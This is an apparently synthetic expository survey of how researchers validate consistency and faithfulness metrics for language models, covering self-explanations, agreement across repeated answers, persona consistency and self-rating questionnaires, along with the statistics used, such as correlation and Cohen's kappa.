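# Validating consistency metrics for language models' self-descriptions and multi-step reasoning

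## Consistency, faithfulness and what validation requires

A consistency metric for a language model is a score for how well two or more of the model's outputs fit together, or how well an output fits the model's behaviour. Researchers may ask a model the same question repeatedly and count how often it gives the same answer, or ask it to describe its habits and check whether it behaves that way. They also compare an answer with the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, or with a self-explanation, the model's account of why it answered as it did. A high score is a reason to trust what a model writes about itself only if the score measures the property it is named after, and often it does not.

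One common test of an explanation's faithfulness adds a phrase to a question and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether its explanation mentions the phrase. Suppose a researcher tells a model that Anna forgot her umbrella, it rained all afternoon, and she walked home, then asks whether she got wet. The model answers yes. When the researcher adds that Anna walked home "through the covered arcade", the answer changes to no, and the model explains: "Anna forgot her umbrella, it rained all afternoon, she walked home through the covered arcade, and so she did not get wet." This explanation passes the test, but because it repeats the whole question, it would have passed whatever phrase had changed the answer. More refined scores have a related weakness. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (2025) reports that scores based on correlation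 are highly sensitive to how wordy the explanations are.

The answer in this case is correct because it matches the facts of the story. The model is also self-consistent, meaning that its explanation supports its answer. The explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and most readers would accept this one. It is faithful only if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and the pass provides very little evidence about that. Perhaps the word "covered" prompted the answer, or perhaps any extra detail about the route would have changed the answer and the model would still have repeated the question.

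### How the four properties come apart

Correctness and self-consistency are the easiest pair to distinguish. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) defines self-consistency as the share of repeated runs that give the most common answer, and accuracy as the share that give the right one. A model that gives the same wrong answer in nine of ten runs has a self-consistency of 0.9 and an accuracy of at most 0.1. Still, in all twelve of the study's comparisons, higher self-consistency was associated with a better chance that the majority answer was right. Agreement is therefore some evidence of correctness, but not a measure of it.

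Faithfulness is harder to establish. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 medical licensing questions and had each model cite the clinical concepts behind its answer. When they deleted each cited concept from the question and asked again, the answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average but shared 8.8% of their cited concepts. The more consistently a model repeated its answer to a question, the fewer of its cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

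Bolla and colleagues' faithfulness score has confounds of its own, things other than faithfulness that raise or lower it, so this result does not show that consistency makes explanations worse. On an easy question, several facts may each point to the diagnosis, so deleting one leaves the answer unchanged even if the model used them all. The score did rise with difficulty. A model that is nearly evenly split between two answers is also more likely to switch after any edit, whether or not the deleted words mattered.

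A model can produce an explanation that fits its answer but misdescribes how it reached that answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that training teaches a model to imitate both answers and explanations, but does not guarantee that it produces them by the same internal process, or even with the same parameters. Existing tests edit the input or the reasoning and compare outputs, without examining the internal process. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that tests presented as measuring faithfulness instead measure self-consistency, which they call "necessary, but not sufficient" for faithfulness. They compare the tester to a policeman questioning a suspect whose story has been consistent so far. Every pass is provisional because the next question may expose an inconsistency.

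They also ran the existing tests side by side on 11 open models and five tasks. On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA 2-7b passed one test on 1% of examples and another on 65%. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, scored at or near either 0% or 100% on every existing test of chain-of-thought explanations. The reason is dull. GPT-2 barely reacts to the edits in those tests, so it does perfectly where an unchanged answer counts in its favour and fails completely where an unchanged answer counts against it. (Their own metric, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and they class it as a self-consistency measure too.)

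The argument goes slightly too far. An edit that flips an answer is an experiment on the model, and it shows that the edited words affect the output, whatever happens inside. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a reading of causal explanation as a set of claims about what would happen if someone altered the thing explained. On that reading, an edit is the right kind of test. In the umbrella case, the flip is good evidence, but the search for a phrase afterwards is weak. "Necessary" is also too strong, at least for agreement across runs, because a model that reached its answer by different routes in different runs could describe each route accurately and still contradict itself.

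*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current faithfulness evaluations do not suit self-explanations at all, partly because removing a comma can change a model's output and evaluators rarely measure that sensitivity separately. When an answer changes after a meaningful edit, the change in meaning may therefore not be the cause.

### No agreed definitions

Much of this dispute goes back to the lack of a definition precise enough to settle it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found no consistent, formal definition of faithfulness in the literature. Everyone accepted the intuition that a faithful explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Nobody had said what a model's reasoning process is, or how to compare two of them. Researchers instead wrote tests for properties they thought a good explanation should have, and Jacovi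 and Goldberg traced those tests to three unstated assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

All of these can fail. Two students can get the same exam marks by different methods, and what the word "not" contributes depends entirely on the word after it.

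Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people should not grade explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who could see how the model worked would not need the explanation. People instead grade plausibility, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines as being convincing whether or not the model was right or the explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argued against comparing explanations with human-written correct ones too, since a faithful explanation of a bad answer should look bad. A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on. They proposed evaluating how faithful an explanation is, on which tasks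 and for which inputs, rather than giving a yes-or-no judgment.

Consistency, too, lacks a common definition and a standard measure, according to *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2019 to 2025. Some authors invent a definition to fit their project, some use a very broad one, and some give none. The definitions sometimes contradict each other. Most metrics score pairs of outputs for similarity and average the results, but the similarity measure ranges from counting shared words to judging whether one text entails another. To sample outputs, some researchers reword the question, while others rerun the same question with more randomness, which can itself create inconsistency by making the model choose words it would normally avoid. The survey itself uses "self-consistency" in one passage to mean that similar inputs yield similar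 explanations, and in another to mean that the reasoning fits the final answer.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, define consistency broadly enough to cover all of these. For two related inputs x₁ and x₂ and the model's outputs y₁ and y₂, a function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) scores how well the outputs fit together, with higher values for a better fit, for instance 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. The model's consistency is the average of φ over many pairs. The inputs can be two wordings of one question, or one can be a question about the model itself, such as which requests it would refuse, in which case φ checks the answer against what the model does. Pres and colleagues note that optimising φ alone can lead to trivial solutions. For example, a model that answers "I cannot say" to everything gets a perfect score on many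 versions of φ, so they combine φ with an ordinary training objective.

### Reliability, validity and controls

Psychologists have spent decades measuring things they cannot observe directly, personality for example, and their vocabulary carries over well.

*Reliability* is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Parcalabescu and Frank ran their tests three times on the same 100 examples, and the results of most tests varied widely because the models wrote different explanations each time. A single run of such a test is therefore weak evidence for ranking two models.

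A measurement is *valid* if it captures the property it is named for. Counting the words in an explanation is perfectly reliable, but it would not be a valid measure of faithfulness.

*Convergent evidence* for validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If two tests both measure faithfulness, they should rank models in roughly the same order. The spread from 1% to 65% for one model on one task is a bad sign, though it does not show which test is at fault.

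*Discriminant evidence* shows that a measure does not track things it should not track. A faithfulness score that rises whenever explanations get longer is probably measuring length. A correlation with accuracy is harder to interpret, because a more capable model might really explain itself better. The score should still distinguish between equally accurate models.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models and found that a benchmark's name can be a poor guide to what it measures. In one widely reported test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may get this wrong, but so may one that reasons poorly, and the test's ranking of models matched rankings from reasoning tests better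 than those from other bias tests. Many benchmarks also use an LLM judge, a language model that rates the outputs of other models. When Desai and colleagues separated those benchmarks from the rest, shared use of a judge predicted similar rankings, but a shared concept no longer did. Two consistency metrics that both depend on an LLM judge could therefore agree because of the judge. These findings are limited because the analysis does not remove the effect of general ability, which raises a strong model's scores on nearly every test.

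*Ground truth* is an independent record of the right answer, which for faithfulness means a record of what caused the model's output. Researchers almost never have one, but they can sometimes create one by editing the facts stored in a model. They can then measure a metric's *diagnosticity*, the share of cases in which it scores the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one.

A *negative control* is a case that lacks the property a metric is meant to measure, so a sound metric should score it low. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites a well-known 2018 example in which Adebayo and colleagues randomly scrambled a model's weights. If an explanation method's output stays the same after that, the method cannot be explaining the model. For self-explanations, the recited question in the umbrella case would serve as a negative control, and the common test fails it.

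### Correlation, error rates and kappa

A *correlation*, one of three statistics that recur in this literature, measures how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise together, at 0 there is no overall trend, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. Bolla and colleagues found a moderate correlation of −0.466 between answer consistency and their faithfulness score, so higher consistency tended to accompany lower faithfulness, with many exceptions. A correlation does not show which quantity affects the other, or whether something else, such as question difficulty, affects both.

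True and false positive rates need to be interpreted together. Suppose 100 added phrases changed a model's answer and its explanations mention 90 of them, while another 100 phrases changed nothing and the explanations mention 85 of those. The true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 85%, so the mentions carry hardly any information about which phrases mattered. Explanations that repeat the whole question would have a rate of 100% on both.

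*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. With p₀ as the observed share of agreement and pₑ as the share expected by chance,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a model answers "yes" to 90% of questions whatever the wording, and two runs have nothing in common except that habit, both answer "yes" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both answer "no" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree 82% of the time by chance. If the observed agreement is 85%, then κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. At that level of agreement, when one run answers "no", the other also answers "no" only a quarter of the time.

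The same 85% agreement can yield a much higher kappa. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is only 52% and kappa is 0.69. Vanbelle and colleagues describe chance as each rater tossing an unfair coin, weighted by how often that rater gives each verdict. Some versions of kappa assume fair coins instead, so chance agreement is always 50%, and the obstetricians and the yes-prone model both score 0.70. Readers therefore need to know which version of kappa the researchers used.

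Studies of language models have both problems. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) corrects its agreement rates for chance so that tests with different formats can be compared, since guessing among five options produces less accidental agreement than guessing between two. But the correction for its multiple-choice tests assumes that every option is equally likely to be guessed, so a model that tends to pick the first option would still have an inflated agreement rate. In *Demo* (2025), three language models labelled the same set of answers. They agreed at a high rate on one category, mainly because all three marked nearly everything "false", and their average kappa over all categories was 0.118.

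### How often researchers check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a widely accepted definition. Some evidence of validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, including those that merely suggested their design better captured what users want. Comparisons with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which can provide convergent evidence, appeared in 35.2%. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

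These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, from code generation to medical exams, and there is little reason to expect consistency metrics to do better, given how poorly they are defined. The percentages are somewhat uncertain, since two reviewers who independently coded a sample of 46 papers had an average kappa of 0.524. This version of kappa calculates chance agreement as if each reviewer had flipped a fair coin.

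## Agreement between repeated answers and conversation turns

Counting how often a model repeats its answer is easy when the question is multiple-choice or numerical. For longer answers, someone has to decide when two of them count as the same, and many of the problems with these metrics come from that decision.

### Ways of comparing answers

Rewording the question makes the test harder, since a model may react the same way to the same string and differently to a paraphrase. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, give a formula for this case. A researcher writes M questions, puts question m into Kₘ equivalent wordings, and collects the outputs. With d as a distance between two outputs and δ as the largest distance that still counts as agreement, the score is

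S = (1/M) Σₘ [number of pairs of outputs for question m with d ≤ δ] / [Kₘ(Kₘ − 1)/2].

S is the share of answer pairs that agree, averaged over the questions. It tends to be lower than the share of the most common answer. If four of five wordings produce "Paris" and one produces "Lyon", the most common answer has a share of 0.8, but only six of the ten pairs agree, so S is 0.6.

The choice of d and δ matters a great deal. Perrier and Bennett allow anything from string matching to automatic contradiction detection, and they count two outputs as consistent if they are "non-contradictory or semantically equivalent". Those are very different standards, because "She grew up in Ohio" and "She likes jazz" do not contradict each other but do not mean the same thing.

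A popular choice for d uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists on a scale from −1 to 1. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses "repeatability" for the similarity of answers to one unchanged question and "reproducibility" for the similarity of answers to five rewordings. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares each answer with the average embedding of all the answers. Because that average includes the answer itself, ten answers with unrelated embeddings would score about 0.32, rather than the 0 they would get from averaging the similarities between pairs of answers.

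Contradiction detection uses a model to classify whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers can treat two answers as equivalent if each follows from the other, or they can prompt an LLM to judge whether the answers contradict each other.

The term "self-consistency" became common in this field through *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022), which used it for a method of choosing an answer rather than a way to measure the model. The method samples several chains of thought and keeps the answer that most of them reach.

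### How well automatic scores match human judgment

If consistency means that answers share a meaning, human judgments can be used to check the automatic scores. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, collected such judgments. They took 50 questions about short stories from a standard dataset and 50 prompts that real users had typed to chatbots, divided the 100 prompts among three small open models (from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families), and generated 10 responses to each. Then 2,976 participants each rated five pairs of responses from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent), for a total of 14,880 comparisons. Wu and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest rating for each pair and averaged the rest.

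They compared these ratings with four automatic scores. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, BERTScore matches the embeddings of individual words, and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) embeds each response as a whole. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the pairs.

| Model and prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, story questions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
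| Gemma, real users' prompts | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama, story questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama, real users' prompts | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, story questions | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, real users' prompts | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Counting shared words did about as well as embeddings overall. The bottom row makes all four scores look better than they are. Participants rated pairs from the story questions a full level more similar, on average, than pairs from the real prompts, so any score that separates short factual answers from open-ended ones will correlate somewhat with their ratings. On the real prompts alone, the correlations run from 0.51 to 0.70.

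Averaging over the ten responses to a prompt reduces some noise. When Wu and colleagues scored each response by its average similarity to the other nine, USE reached 0.80. They also tested a method that doesn't compare responses. At every step, a model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next word or word fragment, and these logits indicate how confident the model was as it wrote. For each response, they computed 16 summaries of this confidence, such as the average probability of the chosen words and the model's greatest uncertainty at any one step. No single summary exceeded 0.75. A weighted combination of all 16 reached 0.82, compared with 0.81 for USE, and took 0.0044 seconds to score 1,000 responses, compared with 23 seconds for USE.

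So the ensemble was faster but hardly more accurate. The comparison also favours it, because Wu and colleagues fitted its weights to human ratings and did not tune USE this way. One of the summaries the selection procedure chose most often was the sum of log-probabilities, whose magnitude grows with the length of the response, so the ensemble may partly have learned that short answers tend to agree.

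Human ratings are imperfect too. In a side experiment that used pairs of identical responses, three of the 20 participants rated a pair below 5, and one of them gave it a 0. The responses were also short, averaging about 53 tokens (words or word fragments), so the correlations may not hold for essays or long chains of reasoning.

### Length and shared wording

One of the largest disagreements between people and USE was over the prompt "Write a recipe for a unique dessert". Participants rated the consistency of the responses at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, while USE rated it at 0.63. Presumably the model proposed different desserts but used the same format and similar words, such as "flour" and "oven". *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes similar cases among models' answers to open-ended prompts. Some sets of answers share an idea, for example that time is a river, while others only reuse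 the word "profound" in the opening sentence. That study also found that answers to reworded prompts were almost as similar as answers to the original, with a difference of only 0.04. This could mean that the models are robust to rewording, or that the embedding rates most answers on a topic as similar.

A simplified calculation shows how much shared wording could matter. Suppose an embedding were a weighted average of one part for boilerplate and one part for content, with weight w on the boilerplate, and suppose the contents of two answers had nothing in common. Their cosine similarity would be

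w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

Two unrelated answers would score 0.5 at w = 0.5 and 0.94 at w = 0.8. Real embedding models do not average this neatly, so the size of the effect has to be measured experimentally.

There are few direct experiments, but *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* includes one. The models answered in a fixed data format with recurring field labels, which might have made all the answers look alike. When the labels were removed before embedding, the measured gain in consistency was 100.8% of its original size. This is decent evidence that the labels did not produce the gain, but it does not show how much they raised the scores themselves, and stock phrases inside the answers were not removed.

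The evidence on length is mostly correlational. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) had 12 models write scientific hypotheses and measured how similar each model's samples were. For new hypotheses, models that wrote more had more similar samples, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.68 on two sets of papers. Length may inflate the measured similarity, or wordy models may repeat themselves more. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites two papers in which the embeddings of longer texts were closer together, which supports the first explanation. It also cites work showing that a few dimensions of an embedding can dominate the cosine similarity.

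An experimenter could easily test how much shared text inflates the similarity score by adding the same paragraph to unrelated answers and recording how far the score rises. Until someone does this for the embedding model in use, high similarity between long or formulaic answers is weak evidence that they agree.

### Agreement and accuracy

Majority answers are more often right when runs agree, but some errors persist no matter how many times the model is resampled. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most likely answer to a question, drew 15 more answers with some randomness, and counted an error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors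 stayed about as common or became slightly more so.

Tan and colleagues then tested ways of detecting errors, including semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing gets 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

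That collapse follows almost entirely from the definition. If all the samples agree, their spread is zero, so a detector that measures spread can't flag the error. It can even do worse than guessing, because some right answers vary. Results for detectors trained on the model's internal activations are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee that they fail. These detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 against 0.86 to 0.96 when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset.

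Asking a different model helps more than asking the same model again. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. (Part of the gap may simply be that the larger model knew more of the answers.)

Testing the reverse case, in which correct answers disagree, requires questions with more than one correct answer. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues built such questions from number sequences in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023). The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is 4x + 3, but a less obvious rule on their list gives 15 again. They asked a model for the next number in one conversation and for the rule in another, then checked whether the rule produced the number. A model that answers 19 in the first conversation and states the less obvious rule in the second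 has given two correct but inconsistent answers.

Bartsch and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, all long since superseded. The number and rule each model gave fitted together 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. They calculated that random choice among valid answers would give 8.5% to 15%. That baseline is probably too low, because a model that always chose the simplest rule would give matching answers across conversations for that reason alone. Instructing the models to choose randomly among valid answers made little difference, as one would expect if they chose the simplest rule by default.

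Agreement between answers also did not reflect the model's considerable uncertainty about which answer to give. Bartsch and colleagues collected these answers with randomness switched off, so the model always gave its most probable answer. When they examined text-davinci-003's probabilities for the next number, other correct continuations almost always ranked above all the wrong ones. The 67% consistency is therefore a best case, and a study that samples with randomness may find less.

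### Personas in conversation

A model rarely gets the same question twice in a conversation, so researchers compare its lines with each other or with a description of the character it is playing. Consistency matters most when models simulate people, such as patients for trainee therapists to practise on. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines three scores. In these scores, P is the persona's written background, r₁ to r_T are the model's lines, and J(x, y) is 1 if an LLM judge finds x and y consistent and 0 if not.

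- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the background: (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ).
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, from the second on, that conflict with no earlier line: (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), with i running over the lines before t.
- Question-answer consistency uses K multiple-choice questions about the background. After each line the model answers all of them, and the score is the share of answers that match the key: (1/(TK)) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ).

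The third score is flawed because the prompt that asks the model for its answers also contains the character's background. A model can praise music festivals for the whole conversation and then look up that its character fears crowds.

To validate the scores, Abdulhai and colleagues had about thirty people rate excerpts of dialogue for consistency on a six-point scale, then reduced the ratings to yes or no. According to their tables, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.55, while people agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. The paper's text gives lower figures for all four, including a kappa of 0.06 among people. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the judge is more reliable than the human raters.

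A more cautious reading is that people disagreed about what consistency was, which makes them a poor standard for validating metrics. Agreement also varied widely around the averages. In open-ended chat, the judge matched people on 94% of line-to-line verdicts but 50% of question-answer verdicts.

The sample dialogues in the appendix show another kind of error, in which the judge's verdict contradicts its own explanation. The judge had to explain its view of a line and then write YES if the line contradicted the persona. In one dialogue about Greek mythology, it described all five of a simulated student's lines as consistent with the student's learning style, but marked three of them YES. The dialogue therefore got a prompt-to-line score of 0.4, when the judge's explanations supported a score of 1.0. Nobody has counted how often this happened, and a percentage of agreement will not reveal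 it.

As conversations grew longer, prompt-to-line consistency gradually fell for Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral, while line-to-line consistency rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that lines that depart from the persona tend to be consistent with each other. For example, a simulated patient who cheers up early in the conversation and stays cheerful has abandoned the role but rarely contradicts the previous line. They also observed that Llama's dialogue was much more varied than Mistral's and linked this to Llama's lower scores.

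They then used prompt-to-line consistency as a training reward. It rose from 0.62 to 0.98 in open-ended chat, from 0.82 to 0.99 for simulated students and from 0.66 to 0.90 for simulated patients. Since the same kind of judge supplied both the reward and the final score, these gains show that training can raise the score, but not whether the personas became better stand-ins for people.

### Repetition and evasion

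An agent that answers every question with "I love spending time with my family" never contradicts itself, and it never contradicts its persona if that persona has a family. A model that answers every question with "I cannot say" also avoids both kinds of contradiction.

Abdulhai and colleagues' samples include something close to this. In a dialogue with a perfect prompt-to-line score, all five lines from a simulated social work student called Anaís are variations on how food brings people together. In another, a woman from West Virginia starts copying the other speaker almost word for word, including a remark about the parks of Duluth. The judge marked those lines as contradicting her background. A line-to-line check would probably have passed them, because they repeat each other. Two dialogues cannot show how common this is. A controlled experiment that varied only the amount of repetition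 would be much better evidence.

For evasion there is real data. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, borrowed from interrogation manuals the idea that a false identity breaks down under linked follow-up questions. In their system, one language model puts 10 demographic questions to a persona, then 40 more that build on its answers, and finally repeats the demographic ones. Another model labels each answer as cooperative or evasive and checks it against everything the persona has said before. The non-contradiction rate N is the share of turns, after the first cooperative one, that contradict nothing earlier. Cooperativeness C is the share of turns with a substantive answer. Internal consistency is their harmonic mean:

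2CN / (C + N).

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. An agent that answers one question in ten and never contradicts itself has C = 0.1 and N = 1.0, and scores 0.2 / 1.1, or 0.18. Its ordinary average would be 0.55.

Kim and colleagues gave the same interview to 63 people and eight groups of 10 persona agents. One group used Character.ai, a commercial service. One used OpenCharacter and another used Consistent LLM, both models trained specifically to play personas. The other five used Gemini 3 Flash with a persona description. The last column shows how often the repeated questions received the same answer.

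| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal consistency | Same answer on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
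| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Five of the eight groups scored better than real people on non-contradiction alone, but none did when cooperativeness was also counted. This is strong evidence that freedom from contradiction is a bad measure of a stable identity.

Consistent LLM, which Abdulhai and colleagues trained to be consistent, almost never contradicted itself. But it gave a substantive answer to only one question in five, often replying with something irrelevant, and it usually changed its demographic details on the retest. We cannot tell from this comparison whether the training reward caused these problems, because Consistent LLM runs on a much smaller model than the five groups that use Gemini, and Kim and colleagues did not test the same model without the training.

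The non-contradiction rate also divides by all the turns after the first cooperative one, including evasive turns, a flaw that the harmonic mean only partly corrects. For Consistent LLM, a rate of 0.96 over 49 turns means about two contradictions, and a cooperativeness of 0.20 means about ten substantive answers. If both contradictions fell among those ten, dividing by substantive answers would give a contradiction rate of one in five, compared with roughly one in 14 for people.

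A metric can also reward cooperation too much. Kim and colleagues calculate a similar harmonic mean for claims about the outside world, combining the share of turns that contain a checkable claim with the share of claims that a web search does not refute. Character.ai scored 0.71 on this measure and people scored 0.66, because Character.ai made more claims, even though the search refuted far more of its claims than of theirs. The measure lowers the score of someone who declines to tell a stranger where they work, and may raise the score of a speaker who invents an employer.

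These results also depend on an LLM judge, but Kim and colleagues had more success validating theirs. Five annotators labelled 200 turns, and the judge's chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.83, close to the 0.89 among the annotators. However, all 200 turns came from four interviews. The human participants, many of them Korean, came through personal referrals, so the human row of the table is a rough benchmark.

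Caspar Oesterheld had models rate written critiques, on philosophy and other conceptual subjects, and compared each rating with the rating for a lightly reworded copy. A model that gives every critique 0.3 is perfectly consistent by this test, so Oesterheld divided the squared difference between the two average ratings, after correcting it for sampling noise, by the variance of the model's ratings over the whole dataset. To score well, a model now has to rate different critiques differently as well as rate equivalent ones alike. Oesterheld points out that a model can still exploit this metric by giving only 0s and 1s, which increases the variance without making consistency any harder.

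Even with that correction, consistency predicted competence poorly. Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and error on the rating task was 0.38, and it fell to 0.19 when Oesterheld included one extreme outlier. Across different prompts and randomness settings for a single model, the correlation was 0.24 for GPT-5 Nano and 0.03 for Claude Haiku 3. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and fairly weak model, was among the most consistent.

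## Questionnaires in which models rate themselves

Researchers also give models questionnaires, in which a model rates how well statements such as "I am the life of the party" describe it. The answers are easy to collect, and if they predicted behaviour, a developer could learn how cautious or agreeable a model is without reading thousands of its responses. A model's answers are highly consistent with one another, but most of the evidence suggests that they don't match how it behaves.

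### Human personality tests

The best case for questionnaires comes from tests written for people. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two tests of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), one with 300 items and one with 44. Scores for the same trait on the two tests had an average correlation of 0.90 in GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM model, compared with close to 0 in models not trained to follow instructions. In the larger instruction-trained models, trait scores also correlated with scores on 11 other questionnaires much as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on agreeableness scored lower on aggression.

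Such correlations require the answers to vary, so Serapio-García and colleagues put one of 50 short biographies into each prompt and reworded the instructions, for 1,250 combinations per model. A correlation of 0.90 therefore means that prompts that make a model sound extraverted on one test also tend to make it sound extraverted on the other, which a model that was good at role-playing would also do. The researchers also found that models told to adopt a trait wrote social media posts that matched it, but the instruction could have produced both the posts and the test answers.

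*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the self-ratings of 12 instruction-trained models with their behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. These included a card game that measures risk-taking and a set of moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer. About 24% of the associations between self-rated traits and task behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but hardly changed how often it gave in to the user.

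This result could mean that models are poor judges of themselves or that the Big Five doesn't describe them well. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with specific behaviours above about 0.20.

### A questionnaire about model behaviour

To separate these explanations, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. In 240 of them, the model rates a statement about itself from 1 to 5. The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

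Contreras then looked for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis, and kept 100 statements in five groups:

- *Responsiveness* covers adapting to the user, structuring answers and showing engagement.
- *Deference* covers staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- *Guardedness* covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests.
- *Boldness* covers originality, confidence and having opinions.
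- *Verbosity* covers disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

The scales are very reliable. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated at least 0.965 with scores from the last 15. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items in a scale hang together, was at least 0.93 for every factor. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r̄ between them,

α = k r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) r̄].

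The verbosity scale has 19 items, so an average correlation of 0.45 between them is enough to produce its alpha of 0.94. Contreras also selected the items because they belonged together. A high alpha shows that the items have something in common, but not that they describe the model's behaviour.

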